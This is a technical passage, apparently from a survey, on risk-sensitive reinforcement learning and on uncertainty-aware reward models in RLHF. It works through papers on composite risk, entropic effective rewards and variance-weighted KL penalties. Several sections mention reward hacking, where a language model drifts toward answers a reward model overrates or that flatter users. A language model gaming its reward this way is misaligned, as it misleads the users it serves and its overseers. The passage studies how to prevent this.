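The rule in the third row penalises only outcome risk. Under each hypothesis, the robot finds the action's certainty equivalent, which is the sure payment that would be as good as the action, and then averages across hypotheses. For X, the certainty equivalent is 1.58² = 2.5 under both hypotheses. Y's outcome is certain under each hypothesis, so its certainty equivalents are 10 and 0, and their average is 5.

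If the robot gives away one vase and never hears back, the tie seems right, since the vase has a 50% chance of reaching the intended niece either way. The other two rules need a further reason for treating the two risks differently, such as many repetitions or a chance to ask.

### Two places for a utility function

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, compare the rules in the first two rows. Their unknown is the environment, not the reward function. The agent has a belief over Markov decision processes and can maximise either the average utility of the return or the average utility of each model's expected return. They favour the latter for applications such as automated driving, where they regard the system as nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty as a lack of information. (One printed formula averages the return over all the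 models before applying the utility function, which would leave no disagreement to penalise. Their later formulas average within each model.)

They state that the utility of the return makes an agent sensitive only to the randomness of the environment. This is incorrect. By the law of total expectation, averaging the utility within each model and then across models gives the same result as averaging it over all possible returns at once:

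E[ E[U(return) | model] ] = E[U(return)]

Because the rule applies the utility function to the return, it penalises spread at the same rate whether the spread comes from outcome risk or reward uncertainty. For example, Y's outcome is certain under each hypothesis, but the rule still values it at 2.5, half its mean. To penalise outcome risk alone, the robot has to convert each model's expected utility into a certainty equivalent before averaging across models.

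Their own utility function is exponential, which leads to entropic risk. (Their β is −1/b here.) For mild caution, entropic risk is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2b. If the robot applies it to the return, the variance is the total from the decomposition above. If the robot applies it to the expected returns, only the second part of that total remains. At b = 10, X and Y are both worth 3.8 when the robot applies entropic risk to the return. When it uses the expected returns instead, X is worth 5 and Y is still worth 3.8.

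One of their algorithms keeps a separate table of action values for every model. In each state it picks the action with the highest average utility across the tables, then updates every table assuming the agent will take that action. Another adjusts a policy by trial and error and gives extra weight to the models in which the policy does badly. They also try a CVaR across models, which is BROIL's risk measure applied to environments instead of reward functions. This measure concentrates on the models with the lowest expected returns, however likely those models are, although they describe it as concentrating on the least likely models.

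The experiments are small. On a grid, the cautious and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically when averaged over about 100 runs, and the risk-seeking ones had higher regret, meaning they lost more relative to the best risk-neutral policy. In an option-pricing task, the agent with b = 1,000 was overly cautious, while those with b = 100 and b = 10 behaved much like an ordinary risk-neutral agent. A larger b should make an agent less cautious, so something other than the risk parameter probably caused the differences.

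### The smooth ambiguity model

Economists have a general form that contains all three rules. In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published the smooth ambiguity model, for a person who doesn't know which of several probability distributions is the true one. The person computes the expected utility under each distribution, passes it through a second function φ, and averages the results:

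value = E[ φ( E[u(return) | hypothesis] ) ]

The function u describes a person's attitude to known chances. If φ is a straight line, the person doesn't care whether the chances are known. If φ is concave, they are averse to ambiguity, and if it is convex, they seek it.

The utility of the return corresponds to a linear φ. The utility of the expected return, which Eriksson and Dimitrakakis recommend, corresponds to a linear u and a concave φ, so the agent is neutral about known chances and averse to unknown ones. Averaging certainty equivalents corresponds to setting φ to the inverse of u. If u is the square root, then φ(x) = x², which is convex, so a robot that is cautious about coin flips and neutral about its own ignorance counts as ambiguity-seeking in this model.

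The coin flip is like a bet on Ellsberg's urn with known contents, and Y is like a bet on an urn whose balls all have the same unknown colour. Most people would therefore choose as the robot in the second row does. But their preference is about what they themselves don't know, whereas here the owner knows which niece should get the vase and only the robot faces the ambiguity.

With exponential functions, the model gives the designer two separate settings. The robot computes a certainty equivalent C(R) within each reward hypothesis, using a parameter b₁, then combines these values across hypotheses with a parameter b₂:

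C(R) = −b₁ log E[exp(−return / b₁) | R]

value = −b₂ log E[exp(−C(R) / b₂)]

For mild caution this is roughly

mean − E[Var(return | R)] / (2b₁) − Var(E[return | R]) / (2b₂)

so each part of the variance has its own price. If b₁ and b₂ are equal, the two steps collapse into one entropic risk over all returns. With b₁ = 200 and b₂ = 50, sending the vase is worth 3.1 and throwing out the letters is worth −0.4. The safe action is worth 3, so the robot accepts the courier's risk but leaves the letters alone, although the two gambles have the same numbers.

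### Composite risk

Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *SENTINEL*, use the same two steps with coherent risk measures such as CVaR in place of utility functions. They apply one measure to the return distribution under each model of the environment and another to the resulting values across models, and they call the result *composite risk*. They prove that it is coherent if both measures are. At q = 0.5, CVaR makes the roles of the two steps easy to see:

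| Measure within each hypothesis | Measure across hypotheses | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | CVaR | 5 | 0 |
| CVaR | Mean | 0 | 5 |
| CVaR | CVaR | 0 | 0 |

The second row is BROIL's CVaR term.

Eriksson and colleagues argue that composite risk is better than adding an outcome penalty to an epistemic penalty, as some earlier methods did with variances, but they prove a narrower claim. They define outcome risk as the average of the within-model risk values minus the risk value of the pooled distribution, which mixes the models' returns. They then add the pooled value back, so it cancels. The remaining "additive" risk is the average of the within-model values, the third row of the table. It contains no penalty for disagreement between models, so it responds less to epistemic uncertainty than composite risk does. A designer could actually add the two penalties by,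 for instance, taking half of the second row and half of the third. That objective is also coherent, and it scores both X and Y at 2.5.

They also ran a numerical test on mixtures of 100 normal distributions, using the CVaR of the pooled data as the standard. The average of the within-model values always understated the risk, and composite risk came closer to the standard, especially at low q. Neither result holds in general. For the vase with the uncertain breakage cost, CVaR at q = 0.2 is −20 under one hypothesis and −45 under the other. The average and the CVaR of the pooled distribution are both −32.5, while composite risk is −45.

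Composite risk can also fail to reflect a possible loss. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, the return is always 0. Under the second, it is 100 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. At q = 0.5, the CVaRs within the hypotheses are 0 and 60. The composite value is 0 because it depends only on the worse hypothesis, so the rare loss of 100 under the other has no effect. The pooled distribution has a CVaR of −10 because its worst half includes that loss.

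If the designer wants the pooled CVaR, the robot can pool the distributions and compute it directly. Composition is useful because it lets the designer set the two levels of caution independently.

### Fewer crashes

Eriksson and colleagues estimated composite risk with an ensemble of four distributional learners, each trained on a random third of the agent's experience. Each learner estimates a return distribution by assigning probabilities to a fixed grid of possible returns. For each action, the agent computes the CVaR of every learner's distribution, then the CVaR of those four values. With equally weighted learners and q = 0.25, the second step selects the lowest of the four values.

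They tested the method in a driving simulator, on a five-lane highway with ten other vehicles. These are averages over 20 runs:

| Method | Average return | Mean of the worst quarter of returns | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner, risk-neutral | 26.0 | 19.5 | 840 |
| Four learners, risk-neutral | 26.6 | 20.9 | 617 |
| Four learners, average of their CVaRs | 26.8 | 21.5 | 646 |
| Four learners, composite CVaR | 27.4 | 24.2 | 341 |

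Caution about outcomes alone made no clear difference to the number of crashes, since the counts of 617 and 646 have standard errors of 100 or more. Adding caution about disagreement between the learners nearly halved the crashes. The experiment doesn't include an agent that was cautious only about disagreement, so it can't show whether that caution would have done as well on its own.

The average return rose along with caution because the simulator's rewards already penalised unsafe driving. Computing time was about 3.4 times that of a single learner. In a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, a risk-neutral ensemble of eight learners dropped the pole 3,533 times, compared with 5,332 times for one learner, but took 35 times as long.

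The method also weights the learners. According to the text, learners far from the ensemble's average should count less, but the published formula gives them more weight. In the worked example, the learner furthest from the average gets a weight of 0.40 and the closest gets 0.26.

### Reading the two parts from an ensemble

The learners in an ensemble can also estimate quantiles. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, use such an ensemble to decide which past experiences an agent should study again. Following *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they split the variance into an epistemic and an aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the variance between the learners' estimates at each quantile level, averaged over all levels. The aleatoric part is the variance of the distribution they get by averaging the learners'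 estimates at each level.

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) instead splits uncertainty by learner. The aleatoric part is the average of the learners' spreads, and the epistemic part is the variance of their means. This matches the decomposition at the start of the section if "spread" means variance.

The two procedures agree for X and Y. They differ when learners predict the same mean return but disagree about the risk. Suppose one learner predicts a guaranteed return of 5 and another predicts an even chance of 0 and 10. Splitting by learner gives an aleatoric variance of 12.5 and an epistemic variance of 0. Splitting by quantile gives 6.25 for each. The learners' disagreement is epistemic uncertainty about how risky the action is, not about its average return. A designer who wants to penalise uncertainty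 about the mean should split by learner.

Either way, the accuracy of the epistemic estimate depends on how well the learners' disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty. Charpentier and colleagues found no explicit theoretical or empirical evidence that ensemble uncertainty estimates shrink as data accumulate, as a posterior's uncertainty should. Learners can also agree on a wrong prediction, so Carrasco-Davis and colleagues add the distance between the learners' predictions and their target to the estimate.

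### From unknown environments to unknown rewards

All of this work on ensembles and composite risk concerns agents that don't know their environment but observe their rewards. The same calculations work if the robot replaces each model of the environment with a reward hypothesis. It can keep one value table or return distribution per hypothesis, use the same transition probabilities for all of them, and apply the two risk measures in the same order.

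Unknown rewards are easier to handle than unknown transition probabilities in one respect. A risk-neutral planner can replace its reward hypotheses with their mean, but it can't in general average its transition hypotheses this way. For example, if a machine is equally likely to survive every shift or to fail on the first, its probability of surviving two shifts is 0.5. A model that uses the average survival rate of 0.5 per shift gives 0.25.

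Reward hypotheses are harder to handle in other respects. They need a common zero and scale before any risk measure can compare them, whereas returns from different environments under one known reward function are already in the same units. The ensemble also needs a different source of disagreement. In the highway experiment, the learners disagreed because each had seen a different part of the agent's experience, including its rewards, and more driving could resolve this. A robot that throws out letters never observes a reward. Training four learners on different parts of its experience would reveal little about the owner's preferences, so each learner needs its own reward function, sampled from the posterior.

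With two measures, the owner's attitude to gambles can also determine how much outcome risk to accept, and the designer's caution about misreading the owner can determine how much reward uncertainty to accept. A single utility function or a single CVaR over all returns applies the same risk attitude to both.

### Cautious about outcomes, optimistic about rewards

Some methods for learning from comparisons include outcome risk in the objective. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill et al., 2024) studies a learner that runs two policies in each episode and receives a person's preference between the two resulting trajectories. A trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. The goal is to find a policy with a high CVaR, or another weighted average of quantiles, under the person's true reward function.

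Unlike BROIL, this method keeps a *confidence set* of every reward function whose predicted choices stay close to those of the best-fitting one, and a similar set of transition probabilities. It discards a policy only if some other policy beats it under every combination in these sets. From the remaining policies, it runs the two whose values could differ most, because comparing them is likely to be informative. In the nieces example, it could give each niece one vase and ask the owner which delivery was better.

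CVaR therefore applies only to outcomes, and the learner seeks out uncertainty about the reward. Zhao and colleagues measure regret, the total amount by which the policies fall short of the best achievable risk-adjusted value. They prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. This guarantee still allows serious mistakes early on, so it suits a simulator better than a study full of irreplaceable letters.

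They give the example of a language model whose responses harm only a minority of users, a harm that training on average harmfulness could miss. Their mathematics doesn't describe that case directly, because it has a single true reward function and takes the CVaR over trajectories, whereas the example concerns differences between people.

### Static and nested risk

Zhao and colleagues consider both static risk measures and *nested* ones, which Rigter calls dynamic. Nested measures apply caution at every step, so it compounds, as in the example of the hundred vases.

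Nested values can differ even when the return distributions are identical. Suppose one courier loses one parcel in a hundred for good, for a reward of −50, and delivers the rest for +10 each. At q = 0.1, the static and nested CVaR are both 4. A second courier mislays one parcel in ten and fails to find one in ten of those, so the same fraction is lost for good. The static CVaR is still 4, but the nested CVaR is −50, because it is calculated as if a mislaid parcel were certain to be lost, and then as if the parcel were certain to be mislaid. Zhao and colleagues call nested measures hard to interpret for this kind of reason, but nested measures make planning easier because the planner can work backwards one step at a time. A static measure is easier to explain, but the best policy under it may depend on what has already happened.

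Comparing whole trajectories shows how good each one was in total but not which steps earned the reward, so Zhao and colleagues accept only risk measures that depend on the total. The static measure clearly does, and they prove that the nested measure does too if the policy can remember the history. A reward already received adds the same amount to every possible total, so the planner can credit the whole reward at the end, work backwards, and get the same result as with separate rewards at each step.

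The two measures differ in how much the learner has to explore. The regret bound for nested risk contains a factor of one over the square root of the smallest nonzero probability with which any policy reaches any state. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the factor is 100. Zhao and colleagues construct problems in which no algorithm could avoid a dependence of this kind. The bound for static risk has no such factor, and for CVaR it grows with 1/q.

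They tested the method on a problem with four states, three actions and six steps, and on a simulated running robot. The method had lower regret than two earlier algorithms for learning from preferences. One of those maximises the average return, so it was at a disadvantage when judged by CVaR. All the preferences were simulated.

### When some answers are false

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* adds an adversary who can flip a limited number of the person's answers. In each episode, the learner runs one policy, and the person says whether its trajectory was better than a fixed reference trajectory. The objective is the static CVaR of the return under the true reward function. Rewards are measured relative to the reference, so all the candidate reward functions have the same zero point.

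The learner again keeps a confidence set, but uses it optimistically. It finds the policy and the reward function in the set that together give the highest CVaR, and runs that policy. At q = 0.5, if failing to reach the right niece counts as 0, Y could be worth 10 and X is worth 0 under either hypothesis, so the optimistic learner chooses Y. BROIL with λ = 0 chooses X. The optimistic learner can risk being wrong because it gets an answer after every episode that corrects it, while BROIL plans for a robot that may get no further answers.

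Caution about outcomes makes errors in the reward function matter more. If the robot believes that a broken vase is worth −100 when it is worth −50, its estimate of the expected return from sending a vase is off by 5. Its estimate of the CVaR at q = 0.2 is off by 25, because breakages make up half of the worst fifth of outcomes but only a tenth of all outcomes. CVaR can magnify an error about the worst outcomes by up to 1/q. In the regret bound, the part due to flipped answers grows with 1/q, while the main part, due to ordinary choice noise, grows with the square root of 1/q. At q = 0.2 these are factors of 5 and about 2.2.

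To limit the damage from flipped answers, the learner gives less weight to an answer when it has little data on the trajectory's features, since a false answer there could change its estimate the most. It also widens the confidence set to allow for the flips. In simulations with 6,000 episodes, 20 flipped answers and known transition probabilities, its average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, depending on how the adversary chose which answers to flip. A version that widened the set but weighted all answers equally had an average regret between 5,367 and 5,505.

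A third version did not account for false answers. It sometimes had lower regret than the robust versions, because its smaller confidence set led to less exploration. But with 80 flipped answers, its confidence set excluded the true reward function at some point in all ten trials.

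## What a predicted spread means in reward models trained on human comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's comparisons, then use it to train a language model to write answers that score highly. Some reward models now output a spread along with the score, and some training methods lower an answer's score when its spread is large. Whether this is sensible depends on what causes the spread. It may reflect limited knowledge of what people want, disagreement between people or noise in their choices, but it seldom reflects outcome risk.

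### Scores and the penalty for drift

Written out, the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)]))

where r is the person's reward function. Developers adjust the reward model until the observed choices are as probable as possible.

The language model is the policy. If developers trained it on the scores alone, it would drift towards answers that the reward model overrates, a failure known as reward hacking. They therefore subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training:

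objective = average score − b × KL(policy, reference)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(policy's probability / reference's probability), and it is zero when the two policies are the same. The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference's probability × exp(r(y) / b)

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with 1/b in place of β and the reference's probabilities as weights.

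### Where outcome risk remains

In this setting, the state is the text so far, and an action adds the next token, which is a word or part of one. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, so the transitions are deterministic, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) points out. Some outcome risk comes from the policy's sampling, since the policy may write a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. The rest comes from what happens after someone uses the answer.

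Suppose the owner asks a language model how to get the vase to a relative, and it recommends the usual courier. The text of the answer is fixed, but the vase still breaks one time in ten. The advice is worth 4 to a risk-neutral owner who knows the courier's record. With enough comparisons, every member of an ensemble would predict 4, so the ensemble's spread would be zero even though the return has a standard deviation of 18. A cautious owner would rate the advice lower, and the reward model couldn't distinguish this caution from a greater dislike of breakages.

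### Ignorance, noise and disagreement

Ensembles and Bayesian last layers are both meant to measure reward uncertainty. An ensemble needs several reward models to produce a spread, but a Bayesian last layer needs only one. That model turns each answer into a list of numbers z and scores it as a weighted sum, θ·z. An approximate normal posterior over the weights θ then gives the score a standard deviation of √(zᵀH⁻¹z). The matrix H grows with each comparison, which shrinks the spread.

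*RewardUQ* states the assumption behind this reading, which is that a person's choice in the Bradley–Terry model is random but the reward function that produces it is not. All the aleatoric uncertainty is then choice noise, and any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Some researchers instead assume that each answer's reward is random, with a variance that the model has to learn, but comparisons provide little information about that variance. For example, the better answer is predicted to win 73% of the time when two fixed rewards differ by 1, and also when two normally distributed rewards, each with a variance of 1, have means that differ by 1.36.

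A Bradley–Terry reward model also treats disagreement between annotators as choice noise. Suppose 80% of annotators value an answer at 2, the other 20% value it at −3, and all of them compare it with an answer they value at 0. The majority prefer it 88% of the time and the minority 5% of the time, so it wins 71% of all comparisons. A single Bradley–Terry reward function fits this rate by giving the answer a value of 0.92. Given enough comparisons, every member of the ensemble would predict 0.92, so there would be no spread, although no annotator gives the answer that value.

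To represent disagreement, a model needs a different kind of output or different data. Dorka (2024) made an early attempt in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, aiming to model aleatoric uncertainty, including the differences between people's values. Dorka's model learns from ratings of single answers on attributes such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For each attribute, it uses quantile regression to predict a distribution of ratings. A second network assigns each attribute a weight based on the prompt, and the model uses these weights to average the attributes' quantiles at each level.

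Both disagreement and differences in quality can widen the predicted distribution. The quantile layers work from fixed features of the answer, so if two answers have similar features but one is better, the difference in their ratings adds to the spread. Averaging can also hide a conflict between attributes. If everyone rates an answer 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, equal weights give it a score of 5 with no spread. The spread also doesn't measure the model's uncertainty about unfamiliar kinds of answers, because quantile layers predict how ratings vary.

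On RewardBench, a benchmark of human comparisons, Dorka's model scored 91.2, while a Bradley–Terry model with the same 8-billion-parameter base scored 83.6. ArmoRM, which also learns from attribute ratings but predicts only a mean for each, scored 90.8, so most of the gain probably came from the ratings. RewardBench uses only a single score per answer, so it can't test the predicted spread. Dorka also trained a language model to maximise the average of −exp(−λ × reward) over the predicted distribution, which penalises low rewards most. This language model produced fewer extremely bad answers than one trained on the mean.

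### One formula for pessimism

Exponential utility ranks answers in the same order as entropic risk. Hahami and colleagues derive entropic risk from a game against an adversary. Let p be the predicted distribution of an answer's reward. The adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q, but pays a price of b × KL(Q, p) for doing so. The answer's *effective reward* is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

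effective reward = minimum over Q of [mean of r under Q + b × KL(Q, p)]

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/b) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

Q(r) = p(r) exp(−r/b) / E[exp(−r/b)]

Taking the logarithm of Q(r)/p(r) and averaging it under Q gives

b × KL(Q, p) = −(mean of r under Q) − b log E[exp(−r/b)]

The mean under Q cancels when this goes back into the first formula, which leaves

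effective reward = −b log E[exp(−r/b)]

Developers can then train the language model as usual, with the effective reward in place of the score.

Three existing rules for combining an ensemble's scores follow from this expression. As b grows, changing the distribution becomes too expensive for the adversary, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As b shrinks towards zero, the adversary moves all the probability to the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule. If the rewards are normally distributed, the effective reward is exactly

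mean − variance / (2b)

so the common rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance is correct for that shape.

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with an ensemble of ten reward models, eight of which give a suspect answer a high score and two a low one. If the high score is 2 and the low score is −3, the ten scores have a mean of 1 and a sample variance of 4.44.

| b | Effective reward | Mean − variance / (2b) | Probability the adversary gives to −3 |
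|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 29% |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.22 | 97% |
| 0.25 | −2.60 | −7.89 | nearly 100% |

The approximation is below the score of every member whenever b is less than about 0.56, and far below at b = 0.25. At b = 1 it is too high, at −1.22 compared with the exact −1.42, because a normal distribution has no separate group of low scores. Hahami and colleagues suggest correcting for skew when an ensemble is large enough to estimate it, but here the next term of the series would lower the value at b = 1 to −3.22, which is further from the exact value.

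They still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. But the variance is also hard to estimate. With five members, the estimate is typically off by about 71% of the true variance.

### Why be pessimistic at all?

Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version of the effective reward, in which uncertainty raises an answer's value above its mean reward instead of lowering it. They treat exp(r/b) as the probability that an answer counts as "optimal" and average that probability over the uncertain reward. The result is b log E[exp(r/b)], which is 1.78 for the ten scores at b = 1. The pessimism therefore comes from assuming an adversary rather than from Bayesian reasoning.

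A risk-neutral learner that will get no further information needs only the posterior mean, so it would use neither version. The KL penalty doesn't change this, because it doesn't depend on the reward function. As with BROIL, the case for pessimism depends on whether the designer distrusts the posterior or especially dislikes large mistakes. Distrust is reasonable when the posterior is an ensemble of ten networks.

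The formula also uses b for both the KL penalty and the adversary. Hahami and colleagues do this for simplicity and say that the two values needn't match. If they match, a developer who lets the policy move further from the reference also makes the reward more pessimistic. Suppose the reference is equally likely to give the suspect answer or one that all ten members score 0. At b = 1, training on the mean raises the suspect answer's probability to 73%, while training on the effective reward lowers it to 20%.

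### The same penalty for different spreads

The ten scores could equally come from ten people. If eight users value an answer at 2 and two value it at −3, its effective reward at b = 1 is again −1.42. Hahami and colleagues write that the variance is useful only if it tracks epistemic uncertainty, but they also offer their formula for any distributional reward model, including Dorka's.

More comparisons will reduce the spread if it comes from ignorance, and the penalty will shrink with it, but if people have a settled disagreement, more data will only confirm that 80% of them like the answer, and the penalty will stay. A language model serving a single user can ask which group the user belongs to. If it gives users in the minority a fallback answer worth 0 to them, it achieves an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 instead of 1. If everyone has to get the same answer, knowing a user's group doesn't help.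 The average over many users will be close to 1, and the penalty then gives extra weight to the two users in ten who lose each time. That may be a good reason to avoid the answer, but it is a judgement about fairness between people, and a designer should choose the penalty's strength on those grounds.

The formula also treats each answer separately. Suppose the policy gives a hundred answers, and each receives eight scores of 2 and two of −3. At b = 100, the formula gives 0.98 for each answer and 98 for the total. This is correct if the errors are independent from one answer to the next. But the same two members might give the −3 every time, perhaps because all the answers flatter the user. The total is then 200 with probability 0.8 and −300 with probability 0.2, and its entropic risk is −142. Shared errors add up across answers, as they did for the boxes of letters, and a penalty on single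 answers doesn't account for this.

A designer could instead apply entropic risk to the policy's average score under each complete reward function, as BROIL does with CVaR. The calculation would then no longer reduce to one adjusted reward per answer. A Bayesian last layer provides what this requires, because each sample of the weights θ scores every answer. It also gives the standard deviation of the difference between two answers' scores, √((z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′)), which may be small even when both scores are very uncertain.

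### Comparing four estimates of uncertainty

How well do such models estimate their own uncertainty? *RewardUQ* tested four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks that share one frozen language model;
- an ensemble of eight versions of a language model, each with its own small set of adjustments in every layer;
- a single fine-tuned language model that produces 20 scores by randomly switching off different parts of its final representation;
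- a Bayesian last layer on a frozen language model.

The researchers trained the reward models on three collections of comparisons, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and evaluated them on RewardBench. The underlying language models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters.

The Bayesian last layer ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on the smallest dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods with a frozen language model improved considerably when that model had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. With a general-purpose starting model, the other two methods did better.

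The predicted probabilities were fairly well calibrated, typically differing from the observed frequencies by less than 0.10 on average. The researchers also computed an upper and a lower limit for each probability and measured how far the observed frequencies fell outside them. This error was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks with the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model.

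A small error of the second kind is weak evidence of a good uncertainty estimate, because limits of 0 and 1 would have no error. Methods therefore also rank higher for confident correct predictions, where "confident" means that the intervals around the two answers' scores don't overlap. But the intervals extend two standard deviations either side of the score for the ensemble of small networks and for the random switching, and only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian last layer. The researchers also simplified H by leaving out weights that are never above a quarter, which at least halves the standard deviation wherever the data outweigh the prior. There, if the full calculation were right, the Bayesian interval would contain the true score at most about 20% of the time, compared with 95% for a normal interval of two standard deviations.

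The limits also leave out errors that the two answers' scores share. To find the highest plausible probability that one answer wins, *RewardUQ* combines the top of its interval with the bottom of the other's. Across the ten reward models that Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan measured earlier, scores on reasoning prompts had a standard deviation of about 2.2, but the difference between two answers' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.3. At two standard deviations, separate intervals would allow the difference to vary by about 8.7 in either direction, whereas the models' disagreement about the difference justifies only 0.6. *RewardUQ*'s centring penalty should shrink this gap, but its formula for the limits doesn't account for what remains.

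The researchers chose not to train language models on these scores, so their ranking of the methods doesn't show which would best prevent reward hacking.

### Eighty training runs

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) did train language models with a penalty for uncertain rewards. They multiplied the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its score:

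score − variance × log(policy's probability / reference's probability)

The policy therefore has to stay close to the reference only where the reward models disagree. While the policy is still near the reference, maximising the average of this expression has much the same effect as subtracting the variance from the score.

The experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and an ensemble of ten reward models. It compared 80 policies trained with the ordinary penalty to 80 trained with the variance-weighted one, using scores from a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward.

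| | Ordinary penalty | Variance-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of the 80 policies | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance between the policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Share that did worse than the reference | 29% | 5% |

The difference in means is well within chance, but the weighted penalty clearly made a bad training run less likely. It is less clear whether knowing each answer's variance helped. As written, the ordinary method gives every answer a penalty weight of 1. If the variances are mostly above 1, as they were in the earlier measurements, the weighted method holds the policy closer to the reference for most answers. A fairer comparison would have included an equally strong penalty with a constant weight.

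Their theory assumes that errors in different answers' scores are independent. Their own earlier measurements contradict this, because nearly all the spread on reasoning prompts was shared by both answers.

Banerjee and colleagues also applied the same penalty to a different kind of spread. They told a large language model that it represented a diverse population and asked it to rate the aesthetic value of a text with an interval, which should be wide if people were likely to disagree. During training they drew each reward at random from the interval, and for evaluation they treated the midpoint as the true reward. They tried two language models for training and three for rating, and the share of policies that did worse than the reference fell in all six combinations. The largest drop was from 36% to 7%, and the smallest drops were 5 percentage points.

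Here the penalty protected training from noisy rewards whose average was, by definition, the "true" reward. Averaging several draws would have reduced the noise without any penalty, and using the midpoint would have removed it. The experiment doesn't test whether a policy should avoid texts that people disagree about, because a text that divides people and one that everyone finds mediocre can have the same midpoint and so the same "true" reward.

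### When judges contradict each other

Lowering the score of every disputed answer can also remove good ones. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) keep a distribution over complete reward functions and evaluate several answers together. They draw n answers from the policy, take the highest score under each reward function, and average those scores.

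In the example of the two nieces, suppose the policy makes two proposals. If it always names the older niece, the average best score is 5. If it chooses at random each time, the probability that at least one proposal names the intended niece is 0.75, so the average best score is 7.5. With only one proposal, both policies score 5. Variety helps because someone can pick the better proposal afterwards, and the objective is optimistic because it is calculated as if they will.

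GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems with a panel of eight simulated judges. Each judge gave an answer a reward of 1 if it matched the judge's own solution. Depending on the setting, six, three or one of the eight solutions were right, and the model had no information about which. Their method was more robust to the wrong judges than ordinary training or two pessimistic rules, one using the lowest of the eight rewards and the other using their mean minus their standard deviation.

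Simple arithmetic shows why pessimism performs badly here. The lowest reward is 0 unless all eight judges accept an answer, so it provides nothing to learn from. If only one judge accepts a correct answer, its mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The second rule therefore gives it −0.21, below the 0 it gives an answer that every judge rejects. The effective reward of Hahami and colleagues would avoid this reversal by giving the correct answer 0.08 at b = 1. The evaluation also suited the new method, since it counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was correct.

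### Risk measured over tokens

Some methods described as risk-aware don't measure the spread of a reward. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the formula for the best policy, whose probabilities are proportional to reference × exp(r/b). Solving for the reward r gives b log(policy / reference) plus a constant for the prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a training objective that contains only the two policies' probabilities.

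Zhang and colleagues add a term for drift from the reference policy. At each position in an answer, they compute log(reference's probability / trained policy's probability) for every token the reference policy might write next, then apply a risk measure such as CVaR or entropic risk to the distribution of these values. They sum the results over the answer. The risk measure is nested, meaning that they apply it again at each token. The distribution describes random sampling by the reference policy. It is neither a posterior over reward functions nor a distribution of human ratings, so the method does not account for uncertainty or disagreement about what people want.

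Suppose the reference gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training changes them to 0.99 and 0.01. The log of the reference probability divided by the trained one is −0.10 for the common token and 2.30 for the rare one. The ordinary KL divergence is the average of these values under the reference, 0.14. The mean of the highest fifth is 1.10, so a CVaR of this kind is much more sensitive to a token that has nearly disappeared. It is not entirely clear which end of the distribution the paper uses, because it defines its risk measures for quantities where higher is better, and here higher means more drift. The mean of the lowest fifth would be −0.10, which would hide the change.

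In tests on film reviews and on dialogues with an assistant, the method predicted people's choices about as well as an earlier token-level version of DPO, or better, and usually drifted less from the reference model. Zhang and colleagues also compared the quality of whole answers with those of a fixed opponent. After a correction for length, the better of their two versions won 55.7% of comparisons, the two versions of the earlier token-level method won 53.0% and 52.2%, and plain DPO won 44.7%. The paper identifies the opponent inconsistently, as a version of GPT-4 and as a 12-billion-parameter open model. Only the second is plausible, since the trained models had at most 2.8 billion parameters.
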